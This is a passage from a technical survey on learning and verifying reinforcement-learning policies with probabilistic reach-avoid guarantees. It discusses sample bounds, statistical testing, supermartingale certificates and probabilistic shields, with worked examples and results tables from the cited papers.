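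Leaving out distant states is safe because a policy that needs them must be slow. If it left the explored states and then reached the goal with probability at least ε/3, its ECD would be above ℓ. Apart from logarithms and constants, the expected number of samples is

|S|⁶ · |A| · ℓ³ / ε⁶.

For the running example with ℓ = 10 and ε = 0.05, this is about 9 × 10¹³. Svoboda and colleagues leave experiments to future work.

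A user with a value for ℓ has the simpler option of using a learner for tasks with a deadline, set to 2ℓ/ε steps. By Markov's inequality, this deadline reduces the success probability of any policy with an ECD of at most ℓ by at most a fraction ε/2, so the learner can find a policy that does nearly as well as any of these, or better. With this deadline, the sample bound that Yang and colleagues use for finitary formulas grows with |S|² instead of |S|⁶, though with ℓ⁴ instead of ℓ³. The learner may return a policy with an ECD above ℓ, which doesn't matter to a user who only cares about the probability.

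If ℓ is too small, the guarantee still holds but covers fewer policies. The algorithm guarantees a policy within ε of the best one whose ECD is at most ℓ. With ℓ = 1 in the running example, that best policy is nearly the same as SHORT and succeeds with probability of about 0.901. With ℓ = 6, it mostly tries LONG eight or nine times and then SHORT, and succeeds with probability of about 0.96. A policy can then meet a threshold of 0.95, although ℓ is still below the ECD of the MDP. If ℓ is at least 10, the guarantee is relative to the best policy overall.

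Svoboda and colleagues therefore call the ECD an external parameter that requires no assumption about the environment. An incorrect p_min can make the learner's result false, while a small ℓ only narrows what the result covers. But to know that no policy at all exceeds the threshold, a user must still be sure that ℓ is large enough, which requires knowledge about the environment.

### Guessing p_min in stages

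Palasamudram and colleagues ask the user for nothing, because their learner replaces p_min with the guess 2^(−k) in stage k. In each stage it simulates, collapses the end components it has found and runs bounded value iteration with the formulas of Ashok and colleagues. The proof that it eventually produces only optimal policies has three steps:

1. From some stage on, 2^(−k) is below the true p_min. The guess is then correct, and with enough simulations the stage returns a policy within 2^(−k) of optimal with probability at least 1 − 2^(−k).
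2. From some later stage on, 2^(−k) is also below the gap between the best and the second-best value of memoryless deterministic policies, so the policy has to be optimal.
3. As in the proof of Le and colleagues, the failure probabilities add up to a finite number, so with probability 1 only finitely many stages fail (the Borel–Cantelli lemma).

They also bound the gap from below. Let D be the largest common denominator of the probabilities of any one action. If two policies have different values, the values differ by at least

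(2D)^(−2|A||S|) · 2^(−2|S|).

Two different values can't be arbitrarily close, because each is a fraction whose denominator can't be too large. For the running example, with D = 10, the lower bound on the gap is about 4 × 10^(−18), while the true gap is 0.1. A user who relied on the bound would wait until stage 58, although the guarantee begins at stage 4.

"Enough simulations" hides a much larger number. The proof requires

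32 · ln(2/δ_P) · r² / (ε² · p^(2r))

samples of each transition, where p and ε are the stage's guesses, δ_P is the error per transition, and r is a deadline that costs at most ε/4. In stage 4 of the running example, r is 19 and the formula gives more than 10^52. Much of this comes from a crude step in the proof, which multiplies the error by 1/p at every time step. Each step only adds an error of at most 2c/p to what is already there, since the probabilities of the next states add up to 1. With this change p² replaces p^(2r), and the requirement drops to fewer than ten billion samples.

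The theorem doesn't cover the experiments by Palasamudram and colleagues, because the program they tested doesn't follow the formula. The program's number of simulations grows only with the square of k and in proportion to the number of states found so far. It also takes extra samples of suspected end components, ends a run that has found no new state for |S|² steps, and stops when the bounds no longer improve enough.

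They ran ten trials on each of their nine benchmarks. The table shows when the success probability of the learned policy settled on some of them:

| Benchmark | states | share of states seen | best probability | stage | samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ij-3 | 7 | 100% | 1 | 1 | 55 |
| philosophers | 956 | 46% | 1 | 2 | 35,487 |
| consensus | 272 | 100% | 1 | 2 | 397,467 |
| rabin | 27,766 | 4% | 1 | 2 | 453,868 |
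| pacman | 498 | 47% | 0.55 | 7 | 9,950,147 |
| csma | 1,038 | 93% | 0.50 | 2 | 569,282,328 |

Another benchmark, zeroconf, is weak evidence for the median of stage 2 because its best probability is 0.00, and a learner can hardly do worse.

In the philosophers benchmark, which models processes that share resources, the bounds began to close only around stage 16. A good policy was available after about 35,000 samples, but the bounds were too loose to prove that its success probability exceeds 0.95 until much later. Testing the policy separately can prove this sooner, because the test doesn't have to consider any other policy. Proving that every policy falls short has no such shortcut, since it depends entirely on the upper bound.

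Even closed bounds are only conditional evidence, because the bounds in stage k are valid if p_min is at least 2^(−k). If a gate opens one time in a million, the bounds can close around 0.9 in an early stage because the learner has wrongly classified the start state as an end component. Stage 16 assumes that no transition has a probability below 1/65,536. Someone willing to assert this can use the bounds as proof, but they have then supplied a value for p_min.

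### Guarantees while learning

A guarantee about the final policy doesn't limit how badly the learner does on the way to it. Majumdar and colleagues instead bound the regret, which they define for K episodes as

R(K) = Σ (v* − v_k), summed over k from 1 to K,

where v* is the best probability and v_k is the probability of success under the policy for episode k. A learner that always picked SHORT in the running example would have a regret of 100 after 1,000 episodes. An algorithm is regret-free if R(K)/K tends to 0. Theirs achieves a regret that grows roughly with √K, with probability at least 1 − δ.

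In each episode, the learner forms an interval for every transition probability and computes the best policy for the most favourable probabilities within the intervals. It follows this policy until the run ends or reaches a deadline set for that episode. Without a deadline, a policy wrongly judged to be good could keep the process in an end component forever. The deadlines are long enough that only a shrinking share of episodes are cut off, and short enough that the regret of the remaining episodes stays small.

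The method requires p_min. It works directly for reach-avoid requirements. For other LTL requirements, a separate procedure uses p_min to learn the graph, which reduces them to reach-avoid requirements. Majumdar and colleagues report that the method needed fewer episodes than the algorithm of Perez and colleagues in tests on a grid.

Palasamudram and colleagues object that a regret-free learner may use suboptimal policies infinitely often. For instance, it could pick SHORT in episodes 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, and its regret would still grow only with √K. Their own learner eventually stops using suboptimal policies, but nobody can tell when it has stopped. A regret bound, by contrast, applies after any given number of episodes.

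A regret bound can help prove that no policy meets a probability threshold, because v* equals the average of the v_k plus the average regret. Suppose the bound limits the average regret to 0.05, and at most 80% of the episodes succeeded or reached their deadline. Then, apart from sampling error, no policy reaches the goal with probability above 0.85.

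## Checking the policy that was found

A search with confidence bounds uses the same samples to find a policy and to support a guarantee about it, but these steps can be separated. A tester can estimate a policy's probability of reaching the goal from fresh runs, whether the policy came from a careful algorithm, a neural network or a guess. The learning algorithm then needs no guarantee of its own. If a badly chosen discount factor leads it to a policy that doesn't meet the requirement, that policy will very probably fail the test.

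### Testing on fresh runs

The tester fixes the policy, the number of runs n and the permitted error δ, then counts how many runs succeed. For a threshold of 0.95 and δ = 0.05, the test may pass an infeasible policy at most 5% of the time.

Suppose the policy is LONG and all n runs succeed. By the one-sided form of Hoeffding's inequality, the true probability of success is at least 1 − √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)) with confidence 1 − δ. For δ = 0.05, this bound exceeds 0.95 once n reaches 600. The exact binomial bound requires only 59 runs, because a policy that succeeds with probability 0.95 or less has n successes in a row with probability at most 0.95ⁿ, which first falls below 0.05 at n = 59. At a threshold of 0.999, Hoeffding's inequality requires about 1.5 million runs, compared with 2,995 for the exact bound.

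*Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards* (Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2024) recommends the exact bound and finds that many verification tools use worse methods. Some use Hoeffding's inequality, which requires more runs than necessary. Others use textbook intervals based on the normal distribution, which miss the true value more often than their stated confidence level allows. The simplest of these has a width proportional to √(q(1 − q)), where q is the observed fraction of successes. After a single successful run, q is 1 and the width is 0, which wrongly implies that the policy is certain to succeed every time.

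A run of LONG takes ten steps on average, so the test takes about 590 steps. Bounded value iteration with only p_min needed about 350,000 samples of LONG to raise its lower bound above 0.95. The test needs less data because it covers only one policy, so if that policy fails, another may still be feasible.

The number of runs needed doesn't depend on the number of states, and the tester has to store only a count, so the test suits neural networks. *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (2023) describes deep statistical model checking, which treats the network as a black box that picks the actions while a formal model of the task supplies the next states. Comparing a network's actions with an expert's in each state can't replace this test. *Formally-Sharp DAgger for MCTS* (2023) gives the example of a policy for crossing a frozen lake that agrees with the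 expert in every state but one, where it steps into a hole. This policy may fail in most runs despite its almost perfect accuracy.

Insisting on 59 successes out of 59 is hard on policies that are good but not perfect. A policy that succeeds with probability 0.99 fails this test almost half the time. Allowing a few failures helps, at the price of more runs:

| Runs | failures allowed | chance that a policy with probability 0.99 passes |
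|---|---|---|
| 59 | 0 | 55% |
| 93 | 1 | 76% |
| 124 | 2 | 87% |
| 181 | 4 | 96% |

All four tests pass an infeasible policy at most 5% of the time, but the tester has to choose one beforehand. Starting with 59 runs and adding more after a failure would give the policy several chances to pass. Budde and colleagues note that the exact interval, like Hoeffding's, loses its guarantee under such repeated checking. To add runs this way, the tester would need a confidence sequence. The one built from the forecast (k + 1)/(n + 2) needs 158 successes in a row instead of 59.

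### Testing many candidates

A learner that produces many policies creates the same problem. If 20 policies all succeed with probability just under 0.95, each passes the 59-run test about 5% of the time, and the chance that at least one passes is about 64%. Dividing the permitted error by the number of candidates fixes this. With δ = 0.05/20, each candidate needs 117 successes in a row, and with a thousand candidates, each needs 194. The search by Henriques and colleagues may test a new policy after each of ten attempts, so each policy would need 104.

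Choosing a policy first and testing it afterwards often requires fewer new runs. The learner can compare its candidates on any number of old runs, pick one, and test only that one on 59 new runs. The new runs are needed because the winner of a comparison has usually benefited from luck, so its results in the old runs overstate how good it is.

### Runs that have to end

A tester has to cut off runs that take too long to reach the goal. For reachability, if the tester counts these runs as failures, the test can only undercount successes, so a policy that passes is still feasible with the stated confidence. But a short limit makes good policies more likely to fail. With a limit of 29 steps, LONG reaches the goal in time with probability 0.953 and passes the 59-run test only about 6% of the time. With a limit of 100 steps, it passes 99.8% of the time.

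Rare transitions therefore make the runs longer. If the gate opens one time in a million, 59 runs are still enough, but they take about 59 million steps in total, and cutting each run off at one million steps would turn 37% of them into failures.

For safety over unlimited time, cutting runs off is misleading because a run that is still safe at the cutoff looks like a success. A platform that collapses with probability one in a million at each step has safety probability 0, yet the probability that it survives all 59 runs of 1,000 steps is 0.94. A run counts as a success for unlimited time only once it has entered a region where it is certain to stay safe, such as the goal in the running example. Recognising such regions from samples requires p_min and, as Budde and colleagues point out, a record of the states visited, so the test no longer runs in a small amount of memory.

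To prove that a policy meets a reach-avoid requirement over unlimited time, a statistical tester only has to observe successful runs, and each success is complete after finitely many steps. Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Policy Learning in Stochastic Control Systems with Formal Guarantees*, consider statistical tests usually inapplicable to such requirements, because a run may violate one by wandering forever, which no finite part of the run can show. This is an obstacle to proving that a policy fails the requirement.

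Simulation cannot show that a policy meets a requirement with probability exactly 1. If all n runs succeed, the exact 95% lower confidence bound on the probability of success is 0.05^(1/n). This is 0.95 after 59 runs and 0.999999 after three million, but it stays below 1 however many runs succeed. To show that the probability is 1, or that the policy stays safe forever, the tester needs an argument about the process itself.

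### A score that proves arrival

Such an argument can take the form of a certificate, a function on states whose properties imply the requirement. The certificate for reaching the goal with probability 1 is a ranking supermartingale. It gives every state s a score V(s) ≥ 0 such that, in every state outside the goal,

V(s) ≥ Σ P(s, a, s′) · V(s′) + ε,

where a is the action the policy picks in s and ε is some fixed positive number. In words, the score falls by at least ε per step in expectation until the run reaches the goal.

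To see why this proves arrival, we can add ε to the score for every step taken so far. This total never rises in expectation before the run reaches the goal. It grows without limit on a run that never arrives, because the score can't fall below 0. By Ville's inequality, a non-negative quantity that never rises in expectation exceeds λ at some point with probability at most its starting value divided by λ. Since λ can be as large as we like, the probability of never arriving is 0.

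The expected number of steps to the goal is a natural score. For LONG, V(start) = 10 and V(goal) = 0. One step after the start, the expected score is 0.1 × 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9, so it falls by 1.

LONG has no such certificate because of the trap, even though LONG never leads there. The inequality has to hold in every state outside the goal, and at the trap it becomes V(trap) ≥ V(trap) + ε, which is impossible. Akshay, Bansal and Mahla (2026) prove in *Certifying Almost-Sure Reachability in Unknown MDPs* that a ranking supermartingale exists exactly when the policy reaches the goal with probability 1 from every state. To certify LONG, one first has to remove the trap from the model, which requires knowing that LONG can't lead to it.

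### Certificates from samples

If the transition probabilities are known, checking a certificate takes one line of arithmetic per state. The first result from Akshay and colleagues is that, when a learner can only sample transitions, no method can verify a proposed certificate, or learn a correct one, with a number of samples bounded by a function of |S|, |A| and 1/δ.

For verification, this follows from the usual rare-transition argument. With the trap removed, the scores 10 and 0 form a valid certificate if and only if the gate has a positive probability of opening, however small.

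The published proof for learning has a gap because it uses the claim that a learner can output a correct certificate only after seeing the rare transition. But the scores 10 and 0 are correct however rarely the gate opens, so a learner could output them without taking any samples. The paper's three-state process has the same problem, since the scores 2, 1 and 0 are always correct there.

The theorem can still be proved with a different example. Suppose a process has two states, X and Y, and leaves each with probability q per step. In one version, X leads to Y and Y leads to the goal. In the other, X and Y are swapped. The score must be higher in X than in Y in the first version, and the reverse in the second. Until the process first changes state, the learner can only guess which version it faces, as with the two gates.

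The positive result uses p_min and an estimated model:

1. Sample every action until the estimated probabilities are close to the true ones. Let η be the total error, the sum of the absolute errors over all transitions.
2. In the estimated model, compute the expected number of steps to the goal from every state by solving a system of linear equations. Let B be the largest of these numbers.
3. If η is below 1/B, the computed scores are also a valid certificate for the real process.

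The third step holds because the scores lie between 0 and B, so an error of η in the probabilities changes the expected next score by at most Bη. In the estimated model the score falls by 1 per step, so in the real process it still falls by at least 1 − Bη. The learner can check this condition with a confidence bound on η. It needs p_min only to bound the number of samples in advance or to justify leaving out a state such as the trap.

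That bound is large. B can be as large as D/(p_min/2)^D, where D is the greatest number of transitions on a shortest path to the goal. The number of samples is polynomial in this quantity, which is about 4.6 trillion for D = 9 and p_min = 0.1. Akshay and colleagues leave open whether the exponential growth in D is necessary.

The condition η < 1/B can also be much stricter than necessary. For LONG without the trap, B is 10, so the estimate of the probability that the gate opens has to be within 0.05 of the true value. By Hoeffding's inequality, this takes about 740 samples at 95% confidence. Seeing the gate open once would have been enough, because that proves the probability is positive.

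Akshay and colleagues tested the condition on seven small processes. For each process, they computed the scores, changed the probabilities slightly, and measured how much the scores fell in the changed version.

| Process | B | η | fall guaranteed by the condition | smallest actual fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| grid, 9 states | 5.0 | 0.010 | 0.950 | 0.998 |
| cycle, moves forward with probability 0.1 | 20 | 0.020 | 0.600 | 0.933 |
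| cycle, one move with probability 0.01 | 82.5 | 0.020 | none | 0.783 |
| cycle, all moves with probability 0.01 | 200 | 0.0167 | none | 0.500 |
| 100 states, one rare transition | 10,667 | 0.010 | none | 0.958 |

The certificate stayed valid in all seven, including the three where the condition failed. But the experiment involved no sampling and tried only one change per process. In the cycle with B = 200, moving 0.006 of probability from the goal to the state with score 200 raises the expected next score by 1.2, so the expected score no longer falls and the certificate breaks. The total error from this change is 0.012, less than in the experiment. The condition is conservative for a typical error but only slightly so for the worst one.

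### Certificates for a threshold below 1

A ranking supermartingale can't certify SHORT for a threshold of 0.85, because SHORT doesn't always arrive. It also can't use the fact that an unsafe state is merely unlikely. Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees*, introduced a certificate for such cases, the reach-avoid supermartingale. For a threshold p below 1, the score V has to meet four conditions:

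- V is at least 0 everywhere.
- V is at most 1 in every initial state.
- V is at least 1/(1 − p) in every unsafe state.
- Outside the goal, wherever V is at most 1/(1 − p), it falls by at least ε per step in expectation.

To become unsafe, a run has to raise its score from at most 1 to at least 1/(1 − p). By Ville's inequality, this happens with probability at most 1 − p. The score falls steadily in expectation, so a run can't stay at lower scores forever without reaching the goal. With probability at least p, the run therefore reaches the goal before becoming unsafe.

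For p = 0.95, an unsafe state needs a score of at least 20. LONG has a certificate with scores of 1 at the start, 0 at the goal and 21 at the trap. The expected score after one step is 0.9, and the fourth condition doesn't apply at a score of 21, so the trap is no longer a problem. With SHORT, the expected score rises to 2.1, so the same scores prove nothing about it. If the trap's score is just above 1/(1 − p), the expected score after SHORT is just above 0.1/(1 − p), which is below 1 only if p is below 0.9. The certificate can therefore prove any threshold up to SHORT's true probability, but none above it.

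Žikelić and colleagues developed the method for continuous states, such as the angle and speed of a pendulum. The next state is f(x, u, ω), where x is the current state, u the action and ω a random disturbance. Both the policy and the score are neural networks, and two programs work on them in turn:

1. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains a first policy, with a reward of 1 in the goal and −1 in unsafe states.
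2. The learner trains the score network, and usually adjusts the policy too, to reduce violations of the conditions at a set of sample points.
3. The verifier checks the conditions over the whole state space. If they hold, the policy has a proof.
4. Otherwise, the verifier adds the points where they fail to the learner's set and makes its grid finer, and the loop continues until time runs out.

The verifier can't check infinitely many states, so it checks the fourth condition at the points of a grid, with a safety margin. If neighbouring grid points are a distance τ apart, the expected score has to fall by more than τ · K. K bounds how fast the two sides of the inequality can change between grid points, and the verifier computes it from the Lipschitz constants of f, the policy and the score. (A function's Lipschitz constant is the most its value can change per unit of distance.) If time runs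 out, the verifier returns "unknown".

Žikelić and colleagues tried three tasks with two or more continuous state variables and a three-hour limit. They also started from a policy with only a fifth of the usual initial training, once keeping it fixed and once letting the loop change it.

| Task | highest proven probability | short training, policy fixed | short training, policy adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|
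| linear system | 93.3% | no proof | 96.7% |
| inverted pendulum | 92.1% | no proof | no proof |
| collision avoidance | 90.4% | no proof | 80.9% |

None of the fully trained policies was proven to reach 95%, though their true probabilities may have been that high. For the linear system, the briefly trained policy ended up with the higher proven figure, so these figures partly measure how well the search for a proof went. The results for fixed policies show that search and proof can't always be separated with this method. Any policy that is good enough can pass a simulation test, but this method often has to alter a policy before it can prove anything about it.

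High thresholds were difficult because the score has to rise so steeply between the initial and the unsafe states. At p = 0.999999, it must go from 1 to a million, which makes the Lipschitz constant huge and the grid impractically fine. In *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates* (2024), Badings, Koops and colleagues instead train the logarithm of the score, which only has to rise from 0 to 13.8, and compute tighter Lipschitz constants. Their program proved 99.9999% on the same three tasks and a harder version of the linear one, in about 40 to 180 seconds on average. Their own version of the older method proved at most 80% on the pendulum and on collision avoidance.

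The program also accepted most starting policies from four other reinforcement learning algorithms, though it again adjusted them along the way. The main obstacle is still the number of state variables, because the grid grows exponentially with it. With three variables, the program proved a probability of at least 99.9999% on one task and 99.99% on another within ten minutes. With four, it took up to 90 minutes to prove 99.99% and succeeded in only five of ten attempts.

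### Dividing a long task

Another way to make proofs easier is to divide the task. In the 2023 paper, Žikelić and colleagues tested this on a square floor with nine rooms, where a robot has to get from the bottom left room to the top right one without touching a wall. Random disturbances push it off course at every step. The original method found no policy with any guarantee for the whole trip.

They therefore divided it into trips between rooms and gave each trip its own policy and certificate. When one policy reaches its target region, the next takes over. Each certificate holds for every state in the region where its trip begins, so multiplying the trips' probabilities gives a guarantee for the whole route. The best route the program could prove has three trips, with probabilities of 72.3%, 61.5% and 74.5%, which give an overall guarantee of 33.0%.

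That is a proof where there was none, but it is far from a threshold of 0.95, for which each of three parts would need about 98.3%. The same paper provides a stronger bound that helps with this. If a run can't jump from a low score to a high one, it needs at least some number N of steps to reach an unsafe state, and the score tends to fall during all of them. If λ is the lowest score in the unsafe states and the expected score shrinks by at least a factor γ per step, the probability of success is at least

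1 − γ^N/λ

instead of 1 − 1/λ. With λ = 100 and γ = 0.99, and the step sizes of the nine-room task, this raises the guarantee from 0.99 to 0.9987.

All these methods for continuous states require the distribution of the disturbances and either the dynamics function f or at least a way to bound its values and its Lipschitz constant, so they don't work for a learner that has only reset() and step(a). If the real pendulum has more friction than the model, the proof doesn't apply to it, and Badings and colleagues leave robustness to such differences for future work. Simulation tests have a similar weakness. *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment* (2026) notes that the conclusions of such tests depend strongly on how well the sampled conditions represent those the robot will meet. But a tester can also do the 59 runs on the real robot,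 if a failed run does no serious harm.

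## Keeping the probability above the threshold while learning or cutting costs

Tests and certificates apply to a finished policy, but a learner that practises on a real robot runs many unfinished ones first, and their failures do harm too. Operators also usually want more than a high probability of success. Once the threshold is met, they would like to save time or energy. The threshold then becomes a constraint on a different objective. (In this section a policy may also meet the threshold exactly, as in the papers discussed here.)

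### Why a bonus for success misses the threshold

Suppose every step in the running example costs 1. SHORT costs 1 and reaches the goal with probability 0.9, while LONG costs 10 on average and reaches it with probability 1. The simplest way to combine the two aims is to minimise the expected cost minus a bonus w for reaching the goal, which gives 1 − 0.9w for SHORT and 10 − w for LONG. The learner picks SHORT if w is below 90, which misses a threshold of 0.95, and LONG if w is above 90, which is more reliable than necessary and costs ten times as much.

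The policy with the lowest average cost that meets the threshold chooses SHORT or LONG with equal probability at the start and then keeps to that choice. It succeeds with probability 0.95 and has an average cost of 5.5. As with the penalty −c for unsafe states, no weight makes this mixture the only optimal policy.

The critical weight also depends on probabilities that the learner doesn't know. If the gate opens one time in a hundred, the critical weight is 990 instead of 90. If SHORT fails with probability 0.06 instead of 0.1, it is 150. Some methods therefore adjust the weight during training, raising it after too many failures and lowering it otherwise. In the example, the weight would eventually fluctuate around 90 while the policy switched between SHORT and LONG. The average over many episodes could meet the threshold, but the policy in use would often miss it.

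### A safety budget

A shield is a program that restricts a learner's actions to keep it safe. Many shields for random processes judge each decision separately, allowing an action if the risk from there on can still be kept below some limit. Small risks can then add up. For example, ten decisions that each carry a 4% risk of an accident carry a total risk of about 34%.

Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, avoid this by making the remaining risk part of the state. For a safety threshold p, the construction works as follows:

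1. For every state s, compute an upper bound β(s) on the smallest achievable probability of ever becoming unsafe. β is 1 in unsafe states. In every other state, some action must keep the average of β over the next states at or below β(s).
2. Replace each state s by pairs (s, q), where the budget q is a number between β(s) and 1. The start state gets the budget 1 − p.
3. At each step, let the policy choose a probability x(a) for every action and a budget α(s′) for every possible next state. Each α(s′) must be at least β(s′), and Σ x(a) · P(s, a, s′) · α(s′) must be at most q.
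4. Train any reinforcement learning algorithm in this larger MDP.

Under the third rule, the budget never rises on average. Because the budget is 1 in every unsafe state, a run enters an unsafe state with probability at most 1 − p. Supermartingale certificates rely on the same argument. The theorem covers every memoryless policy in the larger MDP, including a badly trained one, so training has the same safety guarantee as the finished policy. However, a limit of 5% per run still allows about 50 accidents in 1,000 training runs.

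In the running example, with the trap as the unsafe state and p = 0.95, the starting budget is 0.05. SHORT leads to the trap with probability 0.1, so the policy can't choose it outright. It can toss a fair coin between SHORT and LONG and set the budget to 0 if the robot is still at the start afterwards, which then permits only LONG. This is the lowest-cost policy from before. The policy can also choose LONG and save the budget. If the gate opens, the robot needs no budget at the goal, so the policy can assign the whole budget to the case where the gate stays shut, which raises it to 0.05/0.9. After seven failed attempts the budget is 0.1045, which is enough for SHORT. The policy "LONG seven times, then SHORT" can therefore use the budget to keep track of its attempts.

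β has to be an upper bound because a value that is too low would let the policy take risks it can't afford, so the method uses a version of value iteration that computes upper bounds. With the exact β, the best policy in the larger MDP is also the best among all policies that meet the threshold. With an approximate β, its reward approaches the best possible one as the approximation improves, provided that some policy has a risk strictly below the limit.

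The method requires the transition probabilities, though only those relevant to safety. For a version of the game Pacman, the coins could be left out when computing β, but the computation still involved more than 100,000 states. In all six tasks, the shielded learner stayed within the permitted risk, which ranged from 0.1% to 5%, throughout training. It also earned more reward than two common methods for learning with constraints. It learned much more slowly than an unshielded learner in two tasks where it had to find a detour because the direct route was too dangerous.

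The theorem concerns safety, but it also covers a requirement to reach a goal by a deadline if missing the deadline counts as an unsafe state.

### Shields for unknown probabilities

*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, by Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), extends the budget to unknown transition probabilities. They sample every action in a simulator, compute exact binomial confidence intervals for these probabilities, and require the budget rule to hold for the worst probabilities in the intervals. The guarantee of meeting the threshold then has the same confidence level as the intervals.

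A policy that must meet the threshold despite uncertain risk estimates has to be more cautious. Suppose ten of 100 trials of SHORT ended in the trap, and we know from the graph that LONG can't lead there. The 95% interval for SHORT's risk runs from 0.049 to 0.176. If we assume the upper end, the policy may choose SHORT with probability 0.28 instead of 0.5, which raises its average cost from 5.5 to 7.4. After 10,000 trials, 1,000 of them ending in the trap, the average cost is down to about 5.8.

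The experiments used between 10 and 20,000 samples per action in each state. In one Pacman variant, no shield could guarantee the threshold when there were too few samples. Shields built on plain estimates of the probabilities could always start, but they often missed the threshold at small and moderate sample sizes. Each evaluation had only 15 episodes, so the theorem is better evidence for the robust shields than the measured success rates are.

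When a learner samples in a simulator, accidents happen only there. Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) don't use a simulator in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*. Their learner is given the MDP's graph, estimates the probabilities from its own training runs and recomputes the shield every 1,000 episodes. At first, a cautious shield blocks some actions only because there is no data about them, and a learner that always obeyed the shield would never collect that data. The learner therefore ignores the shield and picks a random action in 5% of its steps, so this method can't keep the probability above a threshold during training.

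This shield doesn't reliably keep the probability of staying safe above the threshold after learning either, because it doesn't limit the total risk over a run. It allows an action if the process can then stay safe for the next h steps with probability at least 0.95, whatever risks the run has already taken. With h = 100, the final policies for avoiding another aircraft were unsafe in 8.3% of runs. In a task with a choice between two roads of 100 steps each, the final policy was unsafe in 40.1% of runs with h = 75 and in none with h = 100. In a task about flying past a gravity well, raising h from 6 to 200 reduced the share of unsafe runs from 47.1% to 1.5%, but it also reduced the reward from 24.6 to 1.2.

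*ProSh* (2025) combines a budget with model-free learning by having the learner estimate the achievable risk. The budget rules hold only approximately, depending on how accurate that estimate is. The budget also limits a discounted cost, which is weaker than a limit on the probability of an accident. At γ = 0.99, an accident at step 200 counts only 0.13 times as much as one at step 0.

### Switching between a reliable policy and a reward learner

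The requirement in *Probabilistic Satisfaction of Temporal Logic Constraints in Reinforcement Learning via Adaptive Policy-Switching* (Lin, Yüksel and colleagues, 2024) is to complete a task by a deadline, such as fetching and delivering a parcel within 62 steps. A fixed policy tries to complete the task, and a separate learner maximises reward without regard to it. Before each episode, the program chooses between them at random.

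It picks the task policy with probability

min(1, p / L),

where L is a lower confidence bound on the task policy's success probability, computed from the episodes in which it was used. If the true success probability is at least L, an episode succeeds with probability at least (p/L) · L = p, even if the reward learner always fails. Suppose p is 0.8 and the task policy has succeeded in 180 of 200 episodes. At the confidence level in the paper, L is 0.832, so the reward learner gets about 4% of the episodes. After 1,800 successes in 2,000 episodes, L is 0.881 and its share is 9%. The reward learner also takes over for the rest of any episode in which the task is already complete.

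At first there are no data, L is below p, and the program always uses the task policy. The guarantee therefore holds from the first episode only if that policy already meets the threshold from every initial state. The shield in *RECREG* (2026) likewise needs a safe policy that stays within the risk limit from every initial state.

Lin and colleagues can check the assumption without the exact probabilities if they know, for every action, which next states are possible and which of them have probability at least 1 − ε, for a known ε. The program works backwards from the deadline to compute the lowest success probability compatible with this information. For one small task, this gave a lower bound of 0.798, while a faster formula gave 0.359. With a threshold of 0.7, only the slower computation would have shown that learning could begin.

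The task policy considers only transitions with probability at least 1 − ε and takes the route with the fewest steps, which isn't always the most reliable one. With ε = 0.1 in the running example, SHORT counts as one step from the goal, while LONG's gate is too unlikely to count. The task policy would choose SHORT and miss a threshold of 0.95 that LONG could meet. The worst-case computation gives 0.9, so the user would at least learn of the shortfall in advance.

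Lin and colleagues guarantee the threshold only with high confidence, because L can be too high by chance. The interval they use is also approximate, and the program recomputes it after every episode. When L is too high, the guaranteed probability falls only slightly. For example, it falls from 0.8 to 0.791 if L is 0.91 and the true value is 0.9. In tests on an 8 by 8 grid, the success rate stayed close to the chosen threshold. An earlier method that removes risky actions succeeded more often than required but collected less reward.

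### A lower bound that can be learned

Neither a model nor a reliable first policy is available in many robot tasks. Pan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning*, instead learn a lower bound on the reach-avoid probability, which they call a reach-avoid probability certificate, together with a policy that reduces costs. For a fixed policy, the bound comes from the equation

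V(x) = max{h(x), min{g(x), γ · E[V(x′)]}},

where x′ is the next state and E the average over the policy's choices and the process. For some positive number M, h is M in unsafe states and −M elsewhere, while g is −M in the goal and positive elsewhere. V is therefore −M in the goal and M in unsafe states. In any other state it is the discounted average of the next values, but never more than g(x). Discounting gives the equation a single solution. If V(x) is negative, the theorem says that the reach-avoid probability from x is at least −V(x)/M.

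For LONG, this bound is the discounted value of arriving, which is 0.990 at γ = 0.999. If the gate opens one time in a thousand, the bound drops to 0.50, although LONG still reaches the goal with probability 1. SHORT's bound is (0.9 − 0.1)γ, or 0.799, while its true probability is 0.9. This gap is almost entirely due to counting falls into the trap as +M, not to discounting. The proof only requires V to be nonnegative in unsafe states, so setting h to 0 there would raise SHORT's bound to 0.899.

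To undo the discounting, Pan and colleagues divide the bound by φ(x), the average of γ^T over successful runs, where T is the number of steps to the goal. For the gate that opens one time in a thousand, φ is also 0.50, so the ratio is 1. They call the ratio an estimate, not a certified bound. With exact values of V and φ, it would still be a lower bound, because −V/M never exceeds φ times the reach-avoid probability. But the algorithm learns both with neural networks, and if the learned φ is too small, the ratio can exceed the true probability. An error in the learned V would invalidate even the original bound.

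The training algorithm uses the ratio to divide the states into two groups. Where the ratio is at least p, the algorithm mainly lowers the cost, and elsewhere it raises the reach-avoid probability. If the two aims would change the policy's parameters in opposite directions, the algorithm removes the conflicting part of each change. None of this guarantees that the policy meets the threshold during training. By the convergence theorem, which covers finite MDPs, the policy approaches a local optimum of the surrogate problem, where small changes to the policy no longer improve it. A far better policy may exist, and the local optimum may not meet the real threshold. The published proof is only a sketch that relies on earlier papers.

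The tests included Hopper and HalfCheetah, two walking robots in the physics simulator MuJoCo with random noise added to their actions, and PointGoal and FixedWing, two tasks without randomness. All used p = 0.5. The table compares the method's average cost with that of Sauté, the method with the next lowest cost, and that of a weighted sum.

| Task | runs that reach the goal | cost | cost, Sauté | cost, weighted sum |
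|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 94% | 43.2 | 56.9 | 106.5 |
| HalfCheetah | 80% | 42.7 | 51.4 | 121.9 |
| PointGoal | 78% | 61.5 | 73.6 | 236.2 |
| FixedWing | 88% | 36.8 | 44.2 | 202.6 |

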